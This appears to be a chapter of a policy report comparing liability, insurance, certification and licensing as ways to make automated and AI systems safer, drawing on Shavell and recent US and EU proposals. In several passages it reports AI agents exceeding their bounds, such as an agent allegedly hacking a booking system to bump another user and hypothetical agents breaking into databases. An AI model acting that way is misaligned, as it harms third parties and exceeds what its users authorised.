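Doubling the damages solves the problem in this last case. The firm now pays $200 million half the time, which has the same expected value as paying $100 million every time, so it buys the safeguard. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award more than the harm only when the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. But doubling doesn't change the incentive of the firm with $10 million, because it can still pay only $10 million of a $200 million award.

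Multiplied damages can make a firm spend too much on safety. If a court doubles damages against a firm that never escapes liability, the firm would pay up to $1.8 million for a safeguard worth $0.9 million. A multiplier can also raise an award beyond what a solvent firm can pay. If victims succeed against a firm only one time in ten, the right award for $100 million of harm is $1 billion, which a firm with $100 million in assets can't pay.

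Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, complain that earlier writers often treated limited assets and the chance of escape as the same problem. A chance of escape reduces every expected payment by the same proportion, whereas limited assets cap payments. The difference matters for precautions that reduce the harm from an accident but not its likelihood. For example, a cut-off switch might leave the chance of an accident at 1% but limit the harm to $10 million. It would prevent $0.9 million of expected harm, the same as the safeguard, and would again save the half-liable firm $0.45 million. The firm with $10 million would save nothing, because an accident would take all its assets with or without the switch.

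Negligence gives firms a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. If courts treat the safeguard as due care, the half-liable firm expects to pay $0.5 million without it and nothing with it, so at a price of $0.5 million it is indifferent between buying and not buying. The firm with $10 million still doesn't buy. This small advantage can disappear, because a careless firm may escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out. One in ten of these accidents would have happened even with the safeguard, so if the half-liable firm never pays for those, the safeguard again saves it only $0.45 million.

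### What a mandate fixes, and what it costs

Now suppose the state requires the safeguard. The expected fine for leaving it out has to exceed only the price of the safeguard, which is much smaller than the harm. If the fine is $10 million and inspectors visit slightly more than 5% of firms each year, even the firm with $10 million in assets will comply, because the expected fine is slightly more than the $0.5 million it would save by leaving the safeguard out. The prospect of losing the same $10 million after an accident had almost no effect, because an accident was so unlikely.

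Mandates are difficult because the state has to know what to require. Another firm runs an older system, and fitting the safeguard would cost it $2 million for the same $0.9 million benefit. A uniform mandate would waste $1.1 million at this firm. Under strict liability, the firm would decline the safeguard and accept expected damages of $1 million, which is also the right decision for society. If liability isn't working at all, a mandate gains $0.4 million at each firm where the safeguard costs $0.5 million, so it does more good than harm only if those firms make up more than about 73% of the total. Regulators could exempt firms with high costs, but then every firm would have a reason to report high costs.

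How serious an authority's lack of information is depends on the activity. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, doubts that an authority could know much about the chance that a particular tree in someone's backyard will fall on a neighbor's garage. By contrast, it is common knowledge that driving explosives through a tunnel is dangerous, and a health agency can find out how to pasteurize milk.

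A mandate also leaves the firm free to ignore whatever harm remains. Suppose the system earns $0.55 million a year before safety costs. After paying for the safeguard, the firm with $10 million in assets has $0.05 million left and expects to pay $0.01 million in damages, so it keeps the system running. But the system still does $0.1 million of expected harm, so society would be better off if the firm shut it down. Full liability would lead the firm to do so.

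### Checking everyone, or only after an accident

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) looks more closely at administrative cost. In its main example, a sprinkler system lowers a restaurant's long-term risk of fire from 4% to 1%, and it costs $500 to check whether a restaurant has one. An inspector who visits every restaurant spends $500 on each, while a court checks only after a fire. Because the threat of damages has already led restaurants to install sprinklers, 1% of them have fires, and the average cost of checking is $5 per restaurant.

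Random inspections narrow this gap, but Shavell proves that negligence liability stays cheaper to enforce as long as the firm can pay the damages. He thinks this explains why courts look into far more than any fire code covers, such as what a restaurant did with paper decorations at a special event. If the firm's assets are small enough, the comparison can reverse, because the threat of damages is then too weak to make the firm take enough care.

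### Why the best rule may be a low one

Shavell's 1983 paper, published in 1984 as a companion to the article on the four determinants, shows that using both rules and liability is often best. The socially best level of care minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under liability, a firm with assets *y* that faces a suit with probability *q* instead minimizes *x* + *p(x)q* min(*h*, *y*), so it takes too little care whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*. Firms differ in *h*, and the regulator knows only how *h* varies across them. With rules alone, the regulator does best to require the level of care that would suit a firm of average riskiness. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little.

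In Shavell's numerical example, the harm is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires firms to spend $86.12 on care. If firms are also liable, have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, the best standard falls to $70. That standard affects only firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm, since the threat of damages leads the rest to spend more than $70. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of suit, the best standard is $76. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, it is $86.12 again, because liability is too weak to lead any firm to spend more than the standard requires.

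The standard is lower when liability also applies because the most dangerous firms keep spending on care for fear of damages. Relaxing the standard then reduces care only at the safer firms, where a high standard was wasteful. A regulator acting alone can't relax it without reducing care at every firm, including the most dangerous. In both cases, the regulator raises the standard until another dollar of care prevents a dollar of expected harm, but with liability it averages that harm only over the firms that the standard binds.

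*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987), a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 1990, reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, every firm can pay and every victim sues, but liability depends on negligence and firms don't know how much care a court will demand. Even if their guesses are right on average, this uncertainty changes their behaviour.

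A firm that is only slightly unsure how much care a court will require tends to take too much. Suppose it has bought the $0.5 million safeguard but sees an even chance that a court would find this just short of adequate. It then expects to pay $0.05 million in damages. It will spend another $0.04 million on testing if that would put its conduct beyond dispute, even if the testing prevents only $0.01 million of harm.

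A firm that is very unsure how a court would judge it tends to take too little care, because the verdict hardly depends on what it does. Suppose it sees a 52% chance that a court would find it negligent without the safeguard and a 48% chance with it. Expected damages are $0.52 million without the safeguard and $0.048 million with it. The saving of $0.472 million is less than the safeguard's price, so the firm doesn't buy it.

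An advance rule raises care in both cases, so it helps only where firms would otherwise do too little. Kolstad and colleagues also find that the best rule in that situation generally requires less than the ideal level of care. The example shows how this can work. Suppose the law requires routine testing, which costs very little and prevents almost no harm. Before the rule, the firm saw a 20% chance that a court would accept even less than this. The rule makes those lenient verdicts impossible, so the other probabilities rise by a quarter, from 52% to 65% and from 48% to 60%. The safeguard now saves the firm $0.59 million, so the firm buys it even though the rule doesn't require it. If the rule had required the safeguard itself, the firm would have gone beyond it and spent too much.

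This argument depends on how firms interpret the rule. Kolstad and colleagues assume that a firm excludes the lenient verdicts without changing the relative odds it assigns to the others, and they acknowledge that their results depend on this assumption. A firm could just as easily take the rule as a hint about what courts will accept, in which case a low standard might make it less careful. How firms react would presumably depend on whether compliance gives them any defence in court.

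### The four determinants when the system is automated

None of these models mentions software, but it is fairly easy to go through the determinants again with an automated system in mind.

Makers usually know much more about their systems than regulators do, which favours liability. A regulator drafting a rule on how Starship's cameras should handle bright advertisements, for example, would have to ask the company for its data on road crossings. Opacity weakens this argument because engineers often can't predict what a complex model will do somewhere new, but their ignorance doesn't make the regulator any better informed. Opacity favours an advance rule only if the regulator knows something the firms don't, or can find it out more easily.

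A regulator will sometimes know more about a risk than firms do. An agency that collects incident reports from every firm might recognize a fault that each firm has seen only once and dismissed. Shavell extends his model to this case by assuming that part of the harm is common to all firms and that only the regulator knows its size. The best standard to use alongside liability rises from $70 to $81 when that part is twice what firms expect, and it is best to have no standard when that part is zero.

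Opacity also makes it hard to predict what a court will consider reasonable care. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering, then a new technology, as their example of great uncertainty about the legal standard, and AI agents are probably in a similar position now. This uncertainty is a reason for a modest advance rule if the law relies on negligence, but it matters much less under strict liability.

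Copying one design across millions of uses matters most for a firm's ability to pay damages. A million human drivers make their mistakes separately, so the damages come to a fairly steady sum each year, but a million copies of one program can make the same mistake in the same week. If each copy does $100 of harm, the total is $100 million at once, and a firm that could have paid those claims over twenty years may not be able to pay them in a month. This favours advance rules, as does any accident whose damages exceed the assets of every firm involved.

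For the biggest AI developers, the argument applies only to very large accidents, because they can pay for ordinary ones. In *Litigation and Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) raise a related objection to the judgment-proof explanation of regulation, that governments often regulate large companies with plenty of money and insurance. They offer a different reason for advance rules, which is that courts sometimes blame safe firms by mistake, and fear of this can keep a firm from offering something useful when most of the benefit would go to other people. More firms will go ahead if a regulator decides beforehand which designs are safe and the law reduces the damages that firms using those designs could owe. This reasoning could apply to a medical AI system, but it supports protecting firms from liability, whereas the judgment-proof argument is that liability is too weak.

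A firm probably has a better chance of escaping suit when software causes the harm. A job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects may never find out that a program was involved, and if pricing software adds two cents to a purchase, no single customer has a reason to sue. Both examples favour advance rules or multiplied damages. But software can keep a complete record of what it did, which a human courier doesn't. The company usually holds that record, so a law requiring firms to keep logs and hand them over would be an advance rule that makes liability work better.

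Liability can also fail to prompt precautions when several firms are behind one system, even if victims always sue and collect. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, study accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where a court later holds liable whichever could have done so more cheaply. Suppose that a developer and a deployer could each install the $0.5 million safeguard, and neither knows the other's costs. If each sees an even chance of being held liable, installing it would save each only $0.45 million in expected liability, so neither does. But their analysis concerns people who can't negotiate beforehand, such as two bystanders on opposite banks of a river where someone is drowning. A developer and a deployer usually have a contract and can agree on who installs the safeguard. The problem is more likely when a developer publishes a model for anyone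 to download.

Copying robots reverses part of Shavell's sprinkler result on administrative cost, because one examination of a design covers every identical robot, whereas every restaurant needs its own inspection. If a $500 inspection covers 10,000 robots, it costs five cents per robot, while the court in Shavell's example costs an average of $5 per restaurant. Examining real software would cost far more than $500, whoever did it. The saving lasts until the next update, when the authority has to examine the new version or let it run unexamined.

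Copies of the same design can also be put to very different uses. Delivery robots of one model all do roughly the same job, so a single standard suits them reasonably well. A general-purpose AI model may draft emails for one customer and control pumps for another, and a safeguard worth having on the pumps could be a waste on the emails. Liability adjusts to the use without anyone having to list the uses in advance, provided that the firm can pay and victims sue.

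### Where the machine's indifference to punishment comes in

The argument so far doesn't depend on whether the machine itself can respond to a threat. The $100 million of harm could come from a boiler, a careless operator or an AI agent. If the figures stay the same, the fully liable firm buys the safeguard and the firm with $10 million doesn't. Anyone who favors advance rules because machines can't be punished therefore has to show that this changes at least one of the four determinants.

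Automation can change several of these conditions. When a person does the work, the law can threaten that person as well as the firm. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets employs an operator who could prevent many of the accidents by staying alert, and who might go to prison for gross carelessness. The operator's fear of prison partly makes up for the firm's lack of assets. If the firm replaces the operator with software, that threat disappears and the firm's limited assets matter more. Likewise, a firm's ability to escape lawsuits matters more when there is no operator to punish.

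Replacing the driver with software also removes some of liability's advantage in using local knowledge. A driver who fears a conviction has a reason to act on things that neither head office nor a regulator could know, such as that the brakes feel soft this morning. Software uses such information only if its designers gave it a way to detect the problem and respond. More of the precautions are now in the design, which an inspector can examine before the vehicle leaves the depot, unlike a driver's attention on a particular afternoon.

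If a company can pay for any harm it is likely to do, and its victims can easily identify and sue it, it already has good reason to make its software as careful as the drivers it replaced. Replacing the driver matters much more when the company has few assets and its accidents are hard to trace, because the driver may have been the only one with much to fear from the law.

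## Can liability reach the people behind an automated system?

When there is no driver to punish, liability can mainly deter the company. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks that is enough. He told Congress in September 2026 that making AI's creators liable for their products is the surest route to safety, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

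There is a good case that liability can reach the people behind an automated system. Courts can make owners pay for harm caused by a dog or a boiler, so they don't need to deter the dog or boiler itself, and chatbots haven't proved much harder so far. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger to book at full price and claim a bereavement discount later. The advice was wrong, and the airline refused the discount. Before a Canadian tribunal in 2024, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. It didn't have to tell the airline how to fix the problem, because Air Canada was better placed than any tribunal to know whether to retrain the chatbot, have it link to the official policy or switch it off.

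California has since put the same principle into a statute, AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm it caused. They keep their other defenses. According to Humanoid Liability, a website on robot law, they can still argue that the AI didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that they took ordinary care.

### From a court's judgment to a line of code

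Liability makes software safer only if a victim sues and wins, the firm loses enough money that its managers pay for a design change, and the change alters what the system does. The C$650 award against Air Canada probably led to very little engineering, though the bad publicity may have had more effect.

Liability sometimes can't make an automated system safer because nobody knows how to prevent the failure. A larger penalty won't provide that knowledge, although it may persuade the firm to keep the system off the market. More often, the problem arises earlier, in court.

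Under negligence, a victim has to show that the defendant could have foreseen this kind of harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian user who wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. His AI agent allegedly got him one by breaking into the booking system and removing another person. The user probably didn't foresee that. The developer might also claim not to have foreseen it, but courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. By late 2026, several developers had disclosed hacking by their own models. So this requirement mainly protects developers from claims by the first victims of each new kind of failure.

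Product liability avoids some arguments about whether the developer was careful enough, but the victim has to prove a defect. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill for a federal product-liability law on AI, would normally require a claimant alleging a bad design to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. An expert can point to a stronger bracket in a case about a car, but a claimant suing over a language model might have to show that different training would have prevented one particular output, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

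Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside the system. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. The AI LEAD Act would similarly let a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause. This works well for red lights because everyone agrees on what the car should have done. A program that screens loan applications is harder to judge this way, because even a good one will sometimes reject a person who would have repaid.

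Several companies may have contributed to the harm, including the model's developer, a cloud provider and the business that customized the agent. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, finds few precedents on which of them should pay or how careful each must be. A developer can use its contracts to shift the cost to smaller customers, who may be unable to test or fix the model.

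Lawsuits are also slow. In the earlier example, a safeguard costing $0.5 million a year prevented $0.9 million of expected harm. If the firm expects to pay six years after an accident, and its investors want a return of 15% a year, that saving is worth only $0.39 million to it today, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. At 10%, the saving is worth $0.51 million, just enough to justify buying it. Courts can reduce this problem by adding interest to awards. But a developer may have replaced the model several times before a judge rules on it, and courts can't do much about that.

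### The nearest human

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term compares this person, who shields the technology from blame, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

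One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Many early accounts attributed the accident to operator error. A firm that expects its operators to take the blame has less reason to fix the panel. It may even want to keep a human supervisor who has too little time or information to intervene.

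Operators sometimes deserve the blame they get, rather than serving as a "moral crumple zone" for failures they had little control over. Estonian law makes the remote driver of a Tallinn taxi fully responsible, which is fair if the driver saw a red light and drove through it, but much less fair if the video had frozen. Arizona's prosecution of the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash raises the same issue.

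### Crimes that nobody intends

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Someone who orders an AI agent to break into a bank's computers commits this crime. But suppose a user asks an agent for cheap flights and the agent breaks into an airline's database to find them. Neither the user nor the developer intended the break-in, and the agent isn't a legal person. Stanciuc quotes a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent could commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

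The statute covers reckless damage only by someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorization, so proving recklessness alone is not enough. Victims can sue under the same statute, but they too have to show a violation.

It is also unclear whether a company is liable for its AI agent as an employer is for an employee. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the research institute LawAI, notes that an employer is liable in this way only if the employee has committed a tort (a civil wrong), and an AI system may not be capable of committing one. LawAI favors giving AI agents legal duties of their own. A court could then find that an agent had breached a duty and make the company behind it pay, without having to treat the agent as human.

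Weil's statement is too strong if it covers every kind of civil claim. The airline could still sue the user or the developer for negligence, which does not require intent. It might not recover much, because courts in many US states refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and the theft of a database may cause only financial losses.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would close the criminal gap by amending the hacking statute, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

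Any developer of an advanced model should know by now that the model can hack, so most cases against developers would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That is close to a negligence test, but with prison as a possible penalty. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison would still work when the company can't pay, since an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to an insurer. But prison would be a harsh penalty while the standard for reasonable safeguards is unsettled, and juries may be reluctant to convict.

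### How far existing law can go

Some lawyers think existing civil law can handle much of this. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators on 30 September 2026 that the common law is flexible enough to apply old liability principles to new situations. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm pointed to state tort law and to the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

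An early ruling gives some support to the idea that liability can reach the people behind an automated system. *AI as a Product*, from UIC Law Library, explains that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide, the court treated the chatbot app as a product and let a design-defect claim proceed, without deciding whether the company was liable. As of December 2025, no court had found a company liable in the chatbot litigation, according to Bexis (2025), who writes for the *Drug and Device Law* blog.

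The optimists are probably right about cases like Air Canada's, in which one company ran the system, an identifiable customer lost money and everyone could read what the chatbot had written. Their case is weaker for autonomous hacking. Ohm agreed that the need to prove intent could limit criminal law there, and he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, which suggests that the common law's flexibility may not be enough.

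### What lawsuits did to medical devices

There is little direct evidence yet on whether liability makes AI systems safer. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied how liability and accidents affect medical devices, where patents and product approvals record what firms designed.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines a sudden rise in the risk of lawsuits over implants. Vitek, the leading maker of a jaw implant, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Other suppliers, fearing similar lawsuits, stopped selling materials to implant makers.

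Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the products at the center of the lawsuits, to measure the effect on other implants. They used difference-in-differences, which here means subtracting the change in patenting for other devices from the change for implants, to remove the effect of anything that affected all medical devices. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices.

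The fall was also significant relative to implant patents by foreign firms, which could more easily get polymers elsewhere. The suppliers' own patenting didn't fall, even at DuPont. So the lawsuits targeted suppliers, but innovation suffered at the firms that needed their materials. Congress exempted most material suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting began a gradual recovery four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they didn't subtract the value of any injuries avoided.

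They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI and robotics, where start-ups depend on large suppliers. A model developer that feared lawsuits over medical uses might forbid those uses. But the comparison is imperfect because DuPont sold a raw material and had no part in designing the jaw implant, whereas a model developer can often change how its model behaves in a customer's product. Exempting AI developers would therefore remove a useful incentive, which exempting DuPont did not.

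Safety innovation can also rise after an accident. In October 2009, a Los Angeles medical center disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT brain scans. The hospital had used the wrong scanner settings. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for radiation safety with patents for other features of the same kinds of machines, and found that safety patenting rose by more than 100% relative to the other patents. Rather than leave the problem to hospital staff, manufacturers made the mistake harder to repeat. Some of the new features were simple alerts, while others used a long-shelved, slower method of building the image that allowed much lower doses.

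The liability rules hadn't changed in this case, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for liability. Patients and hospitals had come to see the scanners as more dangerous, and hospitals became more willing to pay for safer ones. The case shows that manufacturers redesign products when they lose sales because of danger. A lawsuit may have that effect too, especially if newspapers cover it.

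The most direct test is *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026), which follows leading device firms through actual lawsuits. After litigation, both the defendants and other firms in the same device categories became less likely to introduce new products, though Galasso and Luo found no slowdown in patenting. According to a Cato Institute summary of the paper, the new products that did appear had fewer and less severe adverse events than earlier ones, and the sued firms seem to have put more resources into safety. The link between litigation and safer products is an association, and it may partly reflect firms dropping their riskiest projects. Still, the results roughly match the safety improvement that supporters of liability would predict, along with the decline in new products that opponents would predict.

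### Strict liability and its limits

A legislature can make developers strictly liable, so that their liability doesn't depend on whether they took reasonable care. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to do this under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), model legislation from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers strictly liable for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or destroy $1 billion of property. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, and a developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model "acted on its own".

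The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would not cover a developer that reached the same abilities with less computing, which is a weakness because training methods keep improving. Strict liability for catastrophes also does nothing about the judgment-proof problem, since a rich developer that can pay for a $1 billion disaster still can't pay for a pandemic.

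### Paying for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to being much worse. Developers would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still exist and have money.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. A developer worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected liability for the catastrophe is at most $1 million. Suppose also that the same flaw has a 5% chance of first causing a small accident that a court can recognize as a near miss. If punitive damages in that case are $2 billion, the expected payment is $100 million, which equals the expected harm and gives the developer a reason to take the catastrophe seriously.

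The size of the punitive award depends on a court's estimate of how likely the catastrophe was, and nobody knows how to make that estimate well. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, though Weil would drop that requirement. The US Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, although it has also let juries consider harm that could have happened but didn't. The proposal works only for dangers that cause smaller failures first, and a developer could reduce its expected payments by training away the visible ones without fixing their cause.

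### When insurers make good regulators

Compulsory insurance, which Weil also supports, works more easily for smaller sums. The earlier firm, with $10 million in assets, had too little to lose to make the $0.5 million safeguard worth buying. If the law requires it to insure against the full $100 million of harm, a fair premium is $1 million without the safeguard and $0.1 million with it, so the firm buys the safeguard.

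This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is there. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium with or without the safeguard, and the firm saves nothing by being careful. The firm then has less reason to take care than it had before it was insured, because its own $10 million is no longer at risk.

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers get their customers to take effective precautions. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do much of a regulator's work by inspecting customers and pricing their precautions. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), partly because insurers often lack the information or the incentive to do this. Finding out which precautions work is expensive, and rival insurers can copy the findings.

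Insurers do best with frequent, independent accidents of moderate size, such as delivery robots bumping into people, because they can learn from past claims which precautions work. A new AI model has no claims history, and a fault in it can affect every customer at once. For the very largest harms, an insurer can be as unable to pay the damages as the firm it covers.

### American proposals

No federal law yet adopts any of these repairs for AI systems in general. The main proposals differ in what a victim would have to prove.

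| Proposal | Who would be liable | What would trigger liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a dangerous defect | Referred to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Hacking by an agent, plus the knowledge and failures described above | Announced in October 2026 |
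| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm by an agent, even if the developer took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | A catastrophe caused by the model | Published in July 2026 for legislators to adopt |

The AI LEAD Act is the most detailed proposal. A system that violated an applicable safety regulation would be defective with respect to the risks the regulation covers, but compliance wouldn't guarantee a defense. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could recover from the deployer instead, which would give deployers a reason to avoid developers that can't pay. Developers couldn't use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. The bill includes "strict liability", but only for a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, so the victim would still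 have to prove the defect.

Bexis criticizes the bill for basing some findings on chatbot lawsuits that no court had decided, and notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. Such a claim usually covers a unit that departs from its intended design, like a cracked bottle. It is unclear how that would apply to a model that disobeys its developer's specification in every copy.

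By March 2026 the bill had support from Democrats, Republicans and an independent, according to PRIA's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*. That support may not be enough, because the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) is at an earlier stage. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The person bumped from the Australian fitness class is such a third party, since they had no contract with the developer and may never have heard of it.

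Other proposals would reduce liability in return for disclosure. The RISE Act, whose text congress.wiki reproduces, would protect developers from suits over errors when a professional uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and update information about the product, including its known failures, and the protection wouldn't cover recklessness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls such immunity a "carrot" because it encourages companies to disclose information they would otherwise hide from potential litigants. But it could leave the professional liable for errors they may have no way of spotting.

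### Europe's two directives

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed two directives on liability, but only one was adopted. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sued over someone's fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

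The EU's new Product Liability Directive has been adopted, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Liability doesn't depend on fault, but a claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. To make this easier, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely to exist.

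Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that come from their own updates, and a court can consider that a product keeps learning after its sale. However, they can generally escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Lawyers will probably dispute whether this defense covers an AI model's unexpected behavior.

The directive covers property damage, lost data and injury, including recognized psychological harm. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects has to rely on other law, without the help that the withdrawn directive might have given. The new rules also apply only to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Any product-liability claim over the robot that crossed on red in Tallinn in October 2026 will therefore fall under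 the 1985 rules.

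## How do certification, licensing and mandatory safeguards work?

Before an authority can apply an advance rule to a delivery robot, it has to decide what counts as safe and how to tell whether a design qualifies. Aviation regulators have long done this through type certification.

### Approving an aircraft design

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and its *How it Works* (2026) sets out the steps. A company that wanted to sell an automated system, such as a cargo aircraft that lands itself, would have to go through them.

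The company and the FAA first agree on the rules the aircraft must meet, which are called the certification basis. Most come from existing regulations, but some of those may assume that a pilot is looking out of the window. The FAA can issue special conditions for novel features, which might include a rule on what the software must do when fog hides the runway. It can also grant an exemption, or accept an unusual feature that is as safe as the one the rules require.

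The company and the FAA then agree on how the company will show that it complies. For each regulation, the company writes a plan that specifies tests, analyses, inspections or simulations, and the FAA sets what result will count as a pass. Agreeing on this before testing matters because a company that picked its tests after seeing the results could make a poor aircraft look safe.

During testing, FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches the design on paper, so that the test results apply to that design. The FAA also authorizes and oversees flight tests, and the company fixes any problems found. The FAA issues the type certificate after the company certifies that the design meets the agreed rules and the FAA verifies this.

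A manufacturer can build a good design badly, so the FAA separately audits its quality system before granting a production certificate. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the holder can then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft "without further showing".

The last step is ongoing because manufacturers keep changing their products. The FAA's *Order 8110.4C* (2005) distinguishes major from minor design changes. According to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*, a major change needs its own approval, which the FAA issues as a supplement or amendment to the original certificate.

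Production is relatively easy to control for software. A factory can fit one rivet badly, but a copy of a program is normally exact, and an inspector can compare the file on a robot with the approved file in seconds. Changes are much harder to control, because a company can send a new version to its whole fleet overnight.

### Trusting the maker, or licensing the operator

American carmakers certify their own new models against federal safety standards. The regulator tests some cars afterwards and can order a recall, which obliges the maker to fix the fault at its own expense. Self-certification gets good products to buyers sooner, but it leaves some buyers to discover the faults, which is more tolerable when a window sticks than when a brake fails. Software has made recalls cheaper because the maker can often fix the fault remotely, but this doesn't help people the fault has already hurt.

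If Tallinn licensed delivery-robot operators, it could require them to have trained employees, insurance and a staffed phone line. It could also suspend the licence after a crash, which would stop every robot that shared the fault.

The threat of suspension can influence even a firm that can't pay damages, because its owners would quickly lose revenue. But an authority may hesitate to suspend a service that many people rely on, and a firm that expects suspension after every reported incident has a reason to report fewer of them.

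### What an inspector can check

All these procedures check compliance with rules, which come in different forms. A design rule requires a specific feature. A performance rule sets a result and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. A risk-management rule requires the firm to look for dangers and deal with them, without specifying a feature or result.

| Kind of rule | Automated example | What an inspector can check | How an unsafe system could pass |
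|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A delivery robot must have a button that cuts power to its motors | Whether the button is there and works | The robot hits someone before anyone can reach the button |
| Performance | Software that reads scans must find 90% of the tumors in a test set | How many tumors it finds | The hospital's scans differ from the test scans |
| Risk management | A bank must find and control the risks of an AI agent that makes payments | Whether the bank's records are complete and its staff followed them | The bank overlooks a risk and documents the others perfectly |

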